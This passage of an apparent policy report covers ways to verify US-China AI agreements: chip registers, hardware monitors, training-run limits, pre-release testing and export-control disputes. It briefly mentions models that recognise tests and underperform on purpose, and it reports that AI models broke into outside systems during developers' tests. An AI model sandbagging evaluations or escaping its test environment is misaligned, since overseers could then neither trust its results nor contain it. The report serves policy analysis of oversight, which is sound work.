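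Smaller sites are harder to identify. Thousands of data centres, perhaps tens of thousands, draw more than one megawatt, enough for about 1,000 H100s. From above, an AI centre looks like any other data centre and sometimes like a factory. Inspectors who are allowed inside can compare a site's electricity use with what its declared chips should need, but this works badly when a building mixes old and new chips, or AI and ordinary computers. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for hidden buildings.

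### Checking what the chips are doing

An inspector who has located the chips still doesn't know what they are computing. Training a new model and running a finished one consist of the same basic arithmetic.

One approach relies on security features inside the chip. The chip starts only with approved software, which records the model, data and code that the chip uses. The chip then signs the record with a secret key that the chip's owner cannot read, and an inspector later checks the signature. This could give the most complete view of a chip's work. But the chip would have to withstand an intelligence service that owns it and can take it apart. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites an Intel report of 55 flaws found in 2024 in security features of this kind made by Intel and its competitor AMD. Each government would also have to trust chips from the other's companies. If existing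 chips proved not secure enough, replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

Engineers could instead attach separate monitoring devices to chips already in use, after both governments had examined the design. One type copies a random sample of the data that passes between chips, so analysts can compare it with the declared work. Another measures power use or temperature. If a company declares a small job but its chips draw full power for a month, either the job ran very inefficiently or the chips were doing something else. These measurements are imprecise enough that a small forbidden job could go unnoticed. They might also require making and installing millions of devices, one for every chip.

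Inspectors could test the declaration itself by repeating part of the training. The developer would save copies of the model at intervals during training, along with the data and settings. Inspectors would choose a segment at random and rerun it on computers that both governments trust, to check whether it turns one saved copy into the next. This would take far fewer chips than the original run. The hard part is building a computer centre that satisfies the developer that its secrets won't leak and the inspectors that the results haven't been falsified.

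A cruder method would slow the connections between chips. The thousands of chips used to train a large model have to exchange huge amounts of data, but answering users' questions in text requires much less. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips with only slow links between groups. The centre could still run a chatbot but would be very inefficient at training a new large model. Scher and Thiergart think existing equipment could do this without anyone reading the developer's code. The slow links would also hinder permitted work with images and video, and the method may stop working as developers learn to train models over slow connections.

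Each of these methods will sometimes give unclear results. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that a government that gets a suspicious reading should first ask for an explanation, then investigate the site, then demand closer monitoring or a temporary pause, and only then impose partial penalties.

### Interviews and whistleblowers

Large AI projects also involve many people who could reveal a violation. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for its Gemini models. Neither list is likely to include everyone who built and maintained the data centres.

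A whistleblower programme would give such people a safe way to report. They could meet inspectors in person at regular intervals, so nobody would stand out for asking to talk, and they could receive rewards or asylum. The American financial regulator has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026). Interviews can also catch people who don't want to reveal anything, because their accounts may contradict each other. Inspectors under the chemical weapons treaty already have the right to interview staff.

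These methods need almost no new technology, but how well they work depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are. A government could therefore weaken them by restricting the work to a small, carefully watched group. They would probably also not work equally well in the two countries. Staff at American AI companies already talk to journalists and politicians, while a Chinese engineer who spoke to a foreign inspector could be charged with spying. An American on a classified project would face a similar risk.

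### How soon the methods could be ready

Scher and Thiergart graded the methods in November 2024. "High" means they knew of no major technical obstacle. "Medium" means that some invention is needed, but that fewer than 200 experts could probably manage it in a year. The times include design and installation.

| Method | Feasibility | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chips and their locations | High | Under 1 year |
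| Counting chips on site | High | Under 1 year |
| Satellite images, visible and infrared | High | Under 1 year |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | High | Under 1 year |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Under 1 year |
| Interviews | High | Under 1 year |
| Joint watch on data-centre gates | High | Under 2 years |
| Sensors attached to chips | High | 1–3 years |
| Locating chips by timed signals | High | 2–4 years |
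| Proof that the tested and released models are the same | Medium | 1–4 years |
| Repeating parts of a training run | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Secure processor and tamper-proof case around a chip | Medium | 2–5 years |

Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of these figures and call their assumptions very optimistic, which include political will comparable to that behind the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. The estimates also count from the start of a serious effort, so a two-year estimate made in 2024 doesn't mean the method was ready in 2026.

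The later papers give fewer dates but put the methods in a similar order of readiness. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, from July 2025, describes whistleblower programmes as ready to use. It says a determined state would probably get around the chip features and monitoring devices until engineers make substantial progress. In June 2026 Scher still described some methods for checking research as not ready.

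### A training limit in numbers

This example is the author's own calculation and uses assumed round numbers. Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10^26 FLOP. Each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of an H100, but developers achieve only 40 per cent of that in practice, or 4 × 10^14. A single chip would therefore need 2.5 × 10^11 seconds to reach the limit. Ninety days contain about 7.8 million seconds, so reaching it in that time would take about 32,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts a chip, including its share of the other equipment, they would draw about 45 megawatts.

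A site of that size would be hard to hide. With 3,000 chips, the developer would need only about 4 megawatts, which would be much less conspicuous, but the run would take about 965 days. Keeping it secret for more than two and a half years would be difficult, and the model would probably be out of date by the end. The limit therefore works fairly well at first.

Suppose better methods make training three times as efficient each year, so a developer can reach the same ability with a third of the compute.

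| Years after signing | FLOP for the same ability | Chips for a 90-day run | Power | Time with 3,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 32,000 | 45 MW | 965 days |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 10,700 | 15 MW | 322 days |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,600 | 5 MW | 107 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,200 | 1.7 MW | 36 days |

After a year, the run is well below the limit, so the developer no longer has to cheat. The protection also lasts less than 965 days. A developer with 3,000 chips who waited a year for better methods would finish on day 687, nine months earlier than one who started at once.

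Governments could lower the limit every year, but they would then have to inspect more and smaller sites. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) shows how strict the limits could become. Its draft treaty, which the United States and China would lead, bans training above 10^24 FLOP, requires approval and monitoring from 10^22, and forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. At the speed assumed above, 16 chips would reach 10^22 in 18 days but would need almost five years to reach 10^24, so the chip limit supports the training ban. But training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can already download, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and would have been illegal under the treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues concede that the political will for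 such an agreement doesn't exist.

A limit on training also does not cover what developers do afterwards, when they refine a finished model or let it compute for longer on each problem. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* concludes that no agreement could hold back a given ability indefinitely. It sets the more modest aim of letting governments understand the newest abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread. Gan's model of a pause led to a similar conclusion.

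### Safety tests before release

Washington and Beijing can exchange advice on testing models, as Bessent expects them to, without any verification. If they also promised to test models before release, each would want to know that the other's developers had tested the right model and that the test was meaningful.

The first part is mostly an engineering problem. A protected area of the chip runs only code that both governments have approved. This code tests the model and calculates a fingerprint, a short number that changes if anyone alters the model. The inspector receives the test result and the fingerprint but never sees the model. After the developer releases the model, the inspector checks that the public version has the same fingerprint.

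Scher and Thiergart considered this problem nearly solved in theory. In 2024, however, Nvidia's protected mode worked only on single chips, and Nvidia had not designed it to resist advanced physical attacks. The British AI Security Institute has run a small trial of confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. The trial is encouraging, but a company that volunteers is a much easier partner than a rival government.

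Judging the test itself is harder. A developer might make little effort to bring out a model's dangerous abilities, or the model might recognise the test and perform badly on purpose. For now, a test that fails to find an ability does not prove that the model lacks it.

Open-weight models make part of verification easier. American officials can download most Chinese models and test them without asking anyone. Chinese officials usually have to test the leading American models through the companies' services, and the companies may notice. In both countries, however, the most worrying model may be one that a developer uses only internally.

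### Restrictions on research

Restrictions on research would address the yearly gains in efficiency, but they would be the hardest civilian commitment to check. Scher cites a study of the innovations behind the American model Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed around half of them with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide, an amount Scher calls effectively undetectable. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so a secret project would need more chips, and become easier to notice, as it neared a useful result.

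Scher lists 28 measures that might help with verification. Some are for monitoring known companies, for example by placing full-time auditors on the premises. The United States has kept resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. An AI program could read all of a company's code and report only suspected violations, if inspectors could be sure that it saw everything and that nobody had tricked it. Others, such as international search warrants and sting operations, are for finding secret projects.

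Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate for the number of researchers who matter to frontier development, so the number of people to watch is not hopelessly large. He expects a legal ban to reduce frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, but describes this as speculative. If AI systems take over most of the research, there will be fewer people to interview, and copies of a program are much harder to find than scientists. But monitoring a program closely would raise fewer legal objections than monitoring a person.

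Even if all this worked, foreign officials would help decide which ideas a scientist may test, and neither the US nor the Chinese government has shown any interest in that.

### The risk of revealing too much

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites, describe a dilemma in arms control. To reassure the other government, inspectors must see enough to rule out cheating, but seeing that much may leave the inspected country less safe than it was without the agreement.

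The dilemma is severe for model weights, a model's trained parameters. Unlike an inspector who sees a warhead, one who copies the weights leaves with the model itself. Letting foreign experts read the code and run the model freely would therefore make an inspection very convincing, but it would also give them an excellent opportunity for theft. Both countries would have something to lose, since Chinese developers also have unpublished models and methods.

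Confidential methods would ease the dilemma by letting inspectors learn only whether a model or a training run complied. Baker (2023) argues in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that governments managed comparable problems with nuclear weapons and could do so with AI if they prepared. They would need affordable ways to inspect hardware without exposing private data, and an early, incomplete inspection system that they could extend quickly once they wanted to. They might start with a mutual visit to one civilian data centre.

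Most of the verification methods that would protect secrets need years of work. Governments could send inspectors to count chips and read code within a year, but the inspectors would see much more confidential information. An agreement made in a hurry, perhaps after a serious accident, would therefore require more openness than a later one, and the two governments would have had little time to get used to it.

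The locations of military data centres may not be especially sensitive, since the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. But the number of chips inside, or a sudden rise in their workload, could reveal how much intelligence a country can process or when it is preparing an operation. If an agreement exempted military sites, a government could train a forbidden model there, but including them would bring inspectors into buildings that also held military secrets. Scher and Thiergart recommend building AI data centres away from sensitive military installations. This would help with new centres, but only if the armed forces agreed to keep large training runs out of their secret ones.

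Some methods could be used as weapons. A chip that stops working without a licence from an international authority would be very good at preventing violations, but whoever controlled the licences could shut down another country's data centres. Requiring approval from several governments would reduce the danger, though China might still hesitate to make its economy depend on American approval, and the United States might hesitate to depend on China's. An accurate chip register would also disadvantage Beijing by showing Washington how well US export controls were working.

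### Why outsiders cannot check the pledges on human control

To check the 2024 pledge on nuclear weapons, a Chinese inspector would have to see how an American launch order travels from the president to a missile crew, and what software does along the way. The inspector would also learn how to interrupt the order, so no nuclear power is likely to allow such an inspection. Even if one did, a demonstration would show only how the system worked that day, and a later software change could remove the human from the decision without being visible from outside.

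*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* explains that attempts to read a model's inner workings do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. Better technical tools would help only a little, because human control also depends on people and procedures. An inspector who understood the software perfectly might still not know whether an officer would question its advice during an attack.

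The 2026 understanding on military operations is even harder to check, because "involved" has no agreed meaning. A complete recording of an attack might show that an officer had eight seconds to approve a target, and the two governments could still disagree about whether the officer was "involved". Methods for monitoring large data centres would not help much. They are designed to detect work that occupies thousands of chips for months, but a program that chooses targets may be small enough to run aboard a ship.

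Indirect evidence could still make the pledges somewhat more believable. Governments could publish the rules that officers follow and explain them to each other. A government could write false rules for foreign readers, but it has to train thousands of people on the real ones, so a large gap between the two might leak. Foreign observers at an exercise could see whether operations pause for approval. A response faster than any person could give would suggest that a machine had decided, though a slow one would not show that a person had. Staffing and equipment are another clue, since a force with a fully automatic system would not need to pay for crews and secure links for human approval. After an accident, a government could share records of who had approved what, but the other side would have to believe that it had not edited them.

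All of this falls well short of what arms control usually needs. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) points out that states generally rely on reciprocity because no outside authority can force them to comply, and that agreements with clear limits are more likely to succeed. Reciprocity requires each side to notice when the other breaks the rules.

Being unable to verify that a human makes the decision to fire may not matter much for nuclear weapons, because each government has its own reasons for not leaving that decision to a machine. The temptation to do so is stronger in conventional war, where the side that decides faster may win. A Chinese commander who suspects that American ships now fire without waiting for a human cannot rule it out, and may let his own ships do the same.

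## Export controls, rivalry and other obstacles to trust

When governments cannot check a promise, they have to judge whether the other side means it. Chinese officials base that judgment largely on the chip controls, which Washington has tightened repeatedly since October 2022, while American officials base theirs on Chinese hacking, the copying of American models and their experience in Geneva.

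### The chip controls since 2022

Washington said its first export controls were meant to keep China from buying chips and supercomputer parts that could help modernise its armed forces, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). Later rules closed gaps in the earlier ones, and several were issued shortly before or after meetings about AI.

| Date | American rule | AI diplomacy at the time |
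|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | First broad controls on advanced chips and the machines that make them | No government talks |
| 17 October 2023 | Stricter limits on chip performance, with licensing extended to 43 countries | Bletchley two weeks later, Woodside a month later |
| 2 December 2024 | More controls on chipmaking, and 140 additions to a trade blacklist | Lima statement 16 days earlier |
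| January 2025 | Worldwide licensing of AI chips, and controls on model weights | Geneva dialogue lapsing |
| 29 September 2025 | Blacklist extended to companies at least half owned by listed ones | No government talks |
| 19 November 2026 | Limits on renting chips in foreign data centres | Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen the same day |

Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024) summarises the December 2024 round of controls. Jake Sullivan, who had just negotiated the nuclear statement with Beijing, supported them, saying that Washington had to keep its technology from being used against American security. He evidently saw no contradiction between restricting China's chips and talking to China about AI, but the restrictions were probably more noticeable in Beijing than the talks.

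Two of these rules never had much effect. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the January rule (Mondaq, *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, 2025). In November 2025, after trade negotiations with China, it suspended the extension of the blacklist for a year (Swanson, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*, 2025). Beijing could fairly conclude from the suspension that some security controls are negotiable, although American officials usually say they are not.

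### Renting chips abroad

The November 2026 rule dealt with a way around the earlier controls. Chinese companies could not buy the best American chips but could apparently rent time on them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as data centres there began to serve Chinese customers.

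A supplier now needs an American licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that American regulators use for chips. TechCrunch estimates that this equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

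If each chip achieves 40 per cent of its top speed, 750 H100s could repeat the training of DeepSeek-R1 in about five months, but would take more than ten years to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough computing power to train a respectable model without a licence, but not enough to compete at the frontier. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Brazil and the four Southeast Asian countries, with an exception for American companies.

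The way Washington introduced the rule may have damaged trust almost as much as the rule's contents did. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Commerce Department had previously advised that its export rules did not cover providing computing power as a service, and had asked Congress for a new law to cover it. The department now maintains that its 2023 rule already forbade renting these chips to Chinese companies. A Chinese developer that had followed the earlier advice would have little reason to rely on future American assurances.

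The Bureau of Industry and Security announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. This also made the AI dialogue awkward, because Bessent's Chinese counterparts were preparing to discuss shared dangers with him just after his department had helped cut off their companies' access to rented chips.

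### Security or containment

China's foreign ministry called the new rule "typical economic coercion" and accused Washington of suppressing China's high-tech industries (Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*). The commerce ministry said the rule departed from the consensus between the two presidents (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)). Chen Hong of East China Normal University blamed pressure from Congress and power struggles between American departments. WilmerHale also sees signs of a split within the administration.

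The American argument that export controls serve security has some textual support. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation among the uses to be prevented, and it exempts systems that recommend products or videos to customers. Such systems are one of Chinese internet companies' main uses of AI, so the exemption makes it unlikely that the administration simply wanted to hurt those companies.

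But the rule's stated aim is to make it harder for Chinese companies to train advanced models for any purpose. A laboratory that wanted to design medicines would face the same limit as one that worked for the army. Washington argues that nobody can separate civilian from military work in advance, since a model good at chemistry or programming also has military uses. This is a reasonable argument about the technology, but it means that the United States seeks security by holding back a whole Chinese industry. Washington, which calls the rule a security measure, and Beijing, which calls it containment, can therefore both be right.

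Beijing worries that AI safety could become another argument for such restrictions. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) cites a warning to this effect from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster. A September 2026 post from the broadcaster, which the Center for American Progress discusses, set out two principles for the talks: the two sides should distinguish real security threats from mere technological competition, and any rules Washington proposed should apply equally to American companies.

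Both principles are sensible, but the first is very hard to apply. If American officials say a Chinese model is good enough at finding software flaws to be dangerous, they are also saying that it competes well with American models.

### Distillation and cyberattacks

In distillation, a developer puts many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to imitate the answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models, but doing it with a competitor's model without permission can save a great deal of expensive research. It also weakens the chip controls, because a company may need less computing power to copy a skill than to develop it.

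After Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, White House officials publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling American models, and in September the administration issued a cybersecurity warning about the practice. Outsiders can't easily judge these accusations. The stronger model's owner can see suspicious accounts and patterns of questions but may not be able to prove who was behind them, and publishing the evidence could help future copiers avoid detection.

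American complaints about cyberattacks mix two accusations. One is that the Chinese state breaks into American infrastructure, which Beijing has long denied. The other, which Bessent made in November, is that people use Chinese models to carry out attacks. The second could be true even if the Chinese government was not involved, and people can misuse American models in the same way.

In October 2026 Washington ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI. China's commerce ministry responded that the country gives equal weight to development and security and that its companies provide safe and reliable services (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies*, 2026). This response is too general to settle any particular charge. The state broadcaster was sharper, asking in a post whether Washington should first investigate its own companies and make them accept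 outside audits. The Center for American Progress thinks this is mostly happening already, because American states are investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and Illinois will require audits of frontier developers. That seems generous to Washington, since the audits start only in 2028 and the federal government's own framework for reviewing models is secret.

These accusations matter most for talks about cyberattacks, the subject on which the two countries have the most to discuss. According to the Asia Society analysis, biological and nuclear dangers are likely to be easier to discuss, because neither government wants those weapons to spread, whereas each suspects the other of hacking. Yet the 2026 incidents that made an incident channel seem urgent were all intrusions into computer systems.

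Fear of copying also limits access to the models. Anthropic shared Claude Mythos with selected organisations so they could fix flaws in their software before attackers found them. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, about 150 organisations in 15 countries were taking part by July 2026, none of them Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. In June the American government placed export controls on Mythos and on a more restricted version, Claude Fable 5, but it later lifted them for Fable.

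A Chinese hospital may run the same flawed software as an American one, but it cannot use the model that might find the flaws. Chinese researchers also argue that they cannot assess a model's safety without access to it. The Asia Society analysis notes that in Washington this can sound like a request for American technology. That suspicion is understandable given the charges of distillation, but it means Chinese experts have to judge American models mainly by what American companies publish.

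### Chinese open-weight models

The dispute over open-weight models is less one-sided than the dispute over chips. Chinese officials have defended open release since the Bletchley summit. It also benefits China commercially, because foreign companies that build products on a Chinese model are likely to keep using it. Critics see open release as a form of proliferation.

American policy is hard to reconcile with the critics' view. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 praised open models for their "geostrategic value" and promised to support them. MacCarthy and Schonander therefore advise against using the safety talks to make China restrict its models. Beijing would see such a demand as an attempt to weaken its industry. They want the two countries to cooperate instead on making safeguards survive after a user alters a model, a problem nobody has solved.

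The administration considered acting against Chinese open-weight models in 2026, but American technology companies objected. As of September, its review of frontier models did not cover these Chinese models. The Center for American Progress points out that, as a result, Chinese models faced fewer restrictions in the United States than American ones. The October ban on government use reduced this difference only for government agencies.

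Whether an open-weight model is a public good or a danger depends mostly on what it can do. Letting users inspect and adapt a model that translates documents has large benefits and little risk, but it would be indefensible to openly release a model that gives a beginner substantial help with a pathogen. The two governments would need to agree on which abilities should stop a release and who should test for them, even if they disagree about openness in general. Some experts read Xi's call in a July speech for "secure and controllable" AI as a hint that China might restrict its open models if they became dangerous, though so far this is only an interpretation.

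### Testers and decision-makers

In both Washington and Beijing, the people who test models have little say over them. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, cannot stop a release and is politically weak. According to the Asia Society analysis, the White House forced out its new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days after he started in April 2026. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publication of evaluations.

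An executive order that month created a classified process for assessing advanced cyber abilities. Developers can choose to give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before its release. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency has narrower expertise. Since April 2024, it has tested in a top-secret environment whether Anthropic's models can help with nuclear and radiological weapons. People who do such classified work would be very useful in talks about weapons, but they could tell a Chinese delegation very little about it.

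China has several capable testing bodies, including Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, but none has clear authority over frontier models. They also appear to work less closely with developers and security agencies than CAISI does.

Chip policy would also complicate any meeting between the two governments' AI testers. In 2025 the United States put the Beijing Academy of AI, a CnAISDA member, on its trade blacklist. The academy had co-hosted the scientists' meeting that produced the Beijing red lines. The American testers would come from the department that had blacklisted some of their Chinese counterparts.

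Sending more senior politicians solves only half of this problem. MacCarthy and Schonander mention a rumour that Beijing might send Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, to the dialogue. Cai could get a decision from Xi, but he could not explain how a Chinese laboratory tests its models for deception. Bessent and He Lifeng face much the same difficulty.

### How seriously Chinese developers take frontier risk

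Chinese research on frontier AI safety is growing quickly. Concordia AI's 2026 report, as reported in The Korea Times, found that the monthly number of Chinese papers on the subject rose by about 60 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026. Chinese companies have a weaker record, as only five of ten leading developers had published safety results with even one model release during the past year.

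More papers do not necessarily make the models safer, since many of the researchers who write them may have no influence over what a company releases. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI produced the most detailed Chinese framework for severe risks, while China's big commercial developers made vaguer pledges and most did not join the Seoul commitments.

Chinese developers have legal duties that American ones mostly lack. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst interviewed in The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, explains that companies offering generative AI to the public may need security assessments before launch, and that regulators can inspect their training data and algorithms. But these rules apply because a company offers a public service, so a powerful model used only for a company's own research would probably escape most of them.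 The AI Safety Governance Framework recommends that developers check safety during training but does not require it, and it gives outside evaluators no right to observe training.

Amodei has proposed that the United States give independent evaluators the right to work inside a laboratory, with an employee's access, while a model is still in training. This would go well beyond anything China requires, but it was still a proposal in September 2026.

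Western companies publish more than Chinese ones about how they manage extreme risks, and government testers see more of their models. But OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that their own models had broken into outside systems during tests, so their safety frameworks had not been enough. Both companies paused some training, strengthened their safeguards and then largely resumed. The best-known escapes involved American models, but that does not prove that Chinese laboratories are safer. Chinese laboratories may have weaker models or better luck, or they may disclose less. Foreign testers revealed the clearest Chinese case, Kimi K3's behaviour in a British test.

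On this evidence, Chinese scientists and some state-backed laboratories take frontier risk seriously, while most commercial developers have yet to show that they do. Seth Center, who led the State Department's team in Geneva, said in WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026) that more researchers now take the risks seriously and that Chinese leaders speak about safety a little more openly. He also thought that China had become more confident because it had several capable models of its own.

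### The sceptics' case

Center remains doubtful about the talks. He says the Americans took the 2024 dialogue seriously while the Chinese sought geopolitical advantage. He suspects that Beijing may now see another opportunity, since Chinese companies could keep selling their models around the world and say little about safety while American companies warn that their own systems may be unsafe and ask for a slower pace.

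Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former White House official, said in a panel discussion reported by VOA that the United States is ahead in AI but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A limit on development would hurt the United States more, because China could use the time to close the gap. Bessent put the argument more bluntly on 8 September: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

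Sceptics also fear that an agreement would bind only one side, because a broken promise would be more likely to come out in the United States than in China. In Semafor's *Can the US and China really talk AI?*, Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, doubted that China was a trustworthy partner and thought talks would probably involve intellectual property theft. Kimmel has heard critics argue that Beijing likes long negotiations because they delay unwelcome changes.

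The evidence that talks delay export controls is mixed. Washington suspended one export rule after trade talks in 2025, but it issued a stricter one days before the Shenzhen meeting despite the prospect of an AI dialogue. The argument that the country ahead in AI would lose most from a limit is more convincing, though it applies to a pause or a cap on training, not to talks.

McGuire himself thinks talks could help both governments understand the risks, and that tighter export controls would not prevent cooperation on safety. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, he wants agreements that place "some constraints" on China's AI development and "modest constraints" on American capabilities, a difference Beijing would surely question.

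### Narrow talks and safety in parallel

MacCarthy and Schonander reply that technical officials should meet regularly to exchange methods for testing models and preventing misuse, without negotiating or requiring either government to give anything up. Chip controls, access to American models and limits on open release would stay off the agenda. This would address the fear of a one-sided bargain, but it would leave the main causes of distrust unresolved.

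Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment makes a similar proposal, which he calls "AI safety in parallel", in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026). Each country would make its own systems safer for its own security, whatever the other does. Talks would help by spreading good methods and giving each side some idea of the other's precautions. Without any such information, leaders in both countries will assume that the other side is ignoring safety to win.

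Sheehan accepts that some methods could also improve a rival's models. If a technique made a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable, he would want even an adversary to use it. But nobody can calculate such percentages reliably in advance, and two officials could disagree about whether the same technique is safe to share. Where the risk seems too high, Sheehan would have the experts discuss general approaches to testing instead.

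He does not expect the two sides to trust each other. A Chinese official can claim to take a danger seriously without meaning it, but hours of detailed questions usually reveal whether the Chinese side has done any work on it. In Chow (2026), *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, former American officials make the related argument that talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and weaknesses. Beijing would presumably learn about American weaknesses too.

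Sheehan would walk away from the talks if China offered cooperation on safety only to get chips, because he thinks a government that treats safety as a concession will not do the safety work properly. Most American participants in this debate, including McGuire, agree that export controls should stay out of the talks. Kimmel would leave them to the economic channel, where officials already discuss them. But the AI dialogue has been part of that channel since September 2026, which makes the two harder to separate.

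Safety in parallel is the most realistic of these proposals because it needs neither trust nor verification, but it does nothing to slow the race. Even if each government makes its models as safe as it can without falling behind, both may release models before they are safe enough. Sheehan acknowledges that his approach might not be enough.

### What former negotiators think is feasible

Kimmel's poll of seven former officials who had dealt with China under Obama, Trump or Biden gives some idea of where narrow talks could begin. He took his twelve topics partly from a study by Siddiqui and colleagues and partly from news coverage of the new dialogue. The officials gave only nuclear risk and the repair of open-source software a better than even chance.

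When Kimmel combined value and feasibility, four topics came out ahead:

- the help that current or near-future models could give with chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons
- biosecurity controls on models
- risks from non-state actors
- renewed talks on nuclear risk

Kimmel says the first three succeeded because experts can discuss them in technical terms and the two governments' interests mostly agree. He suggests a working group that would start with easy exchanges of information.

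The poll is too small to rank the topics with confidence. If one of the seven officials had changed a score by two points, the group's average would have moved by almost 0.3 on a five-point scale, which could easily decide whether a topic passes the halfway mark. Kimmel also recruited respondents through his own contacts and referrals. The officials were all American, but feasibility depends at least as much on what Beijing would accept.

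Their doubts are still worth taking seriously, because they have watched many agreements with China fail. Even repairing open-source software, one of their two preferred options, would require close cooperation, as Kimmel notes. American experts would have to share what they found with their best models, or let Chinese experts use the models. Paul Triolo, whom MacCarthy and Schonander quote, calls Chinese access to those models "politically radioactive" in Washington.
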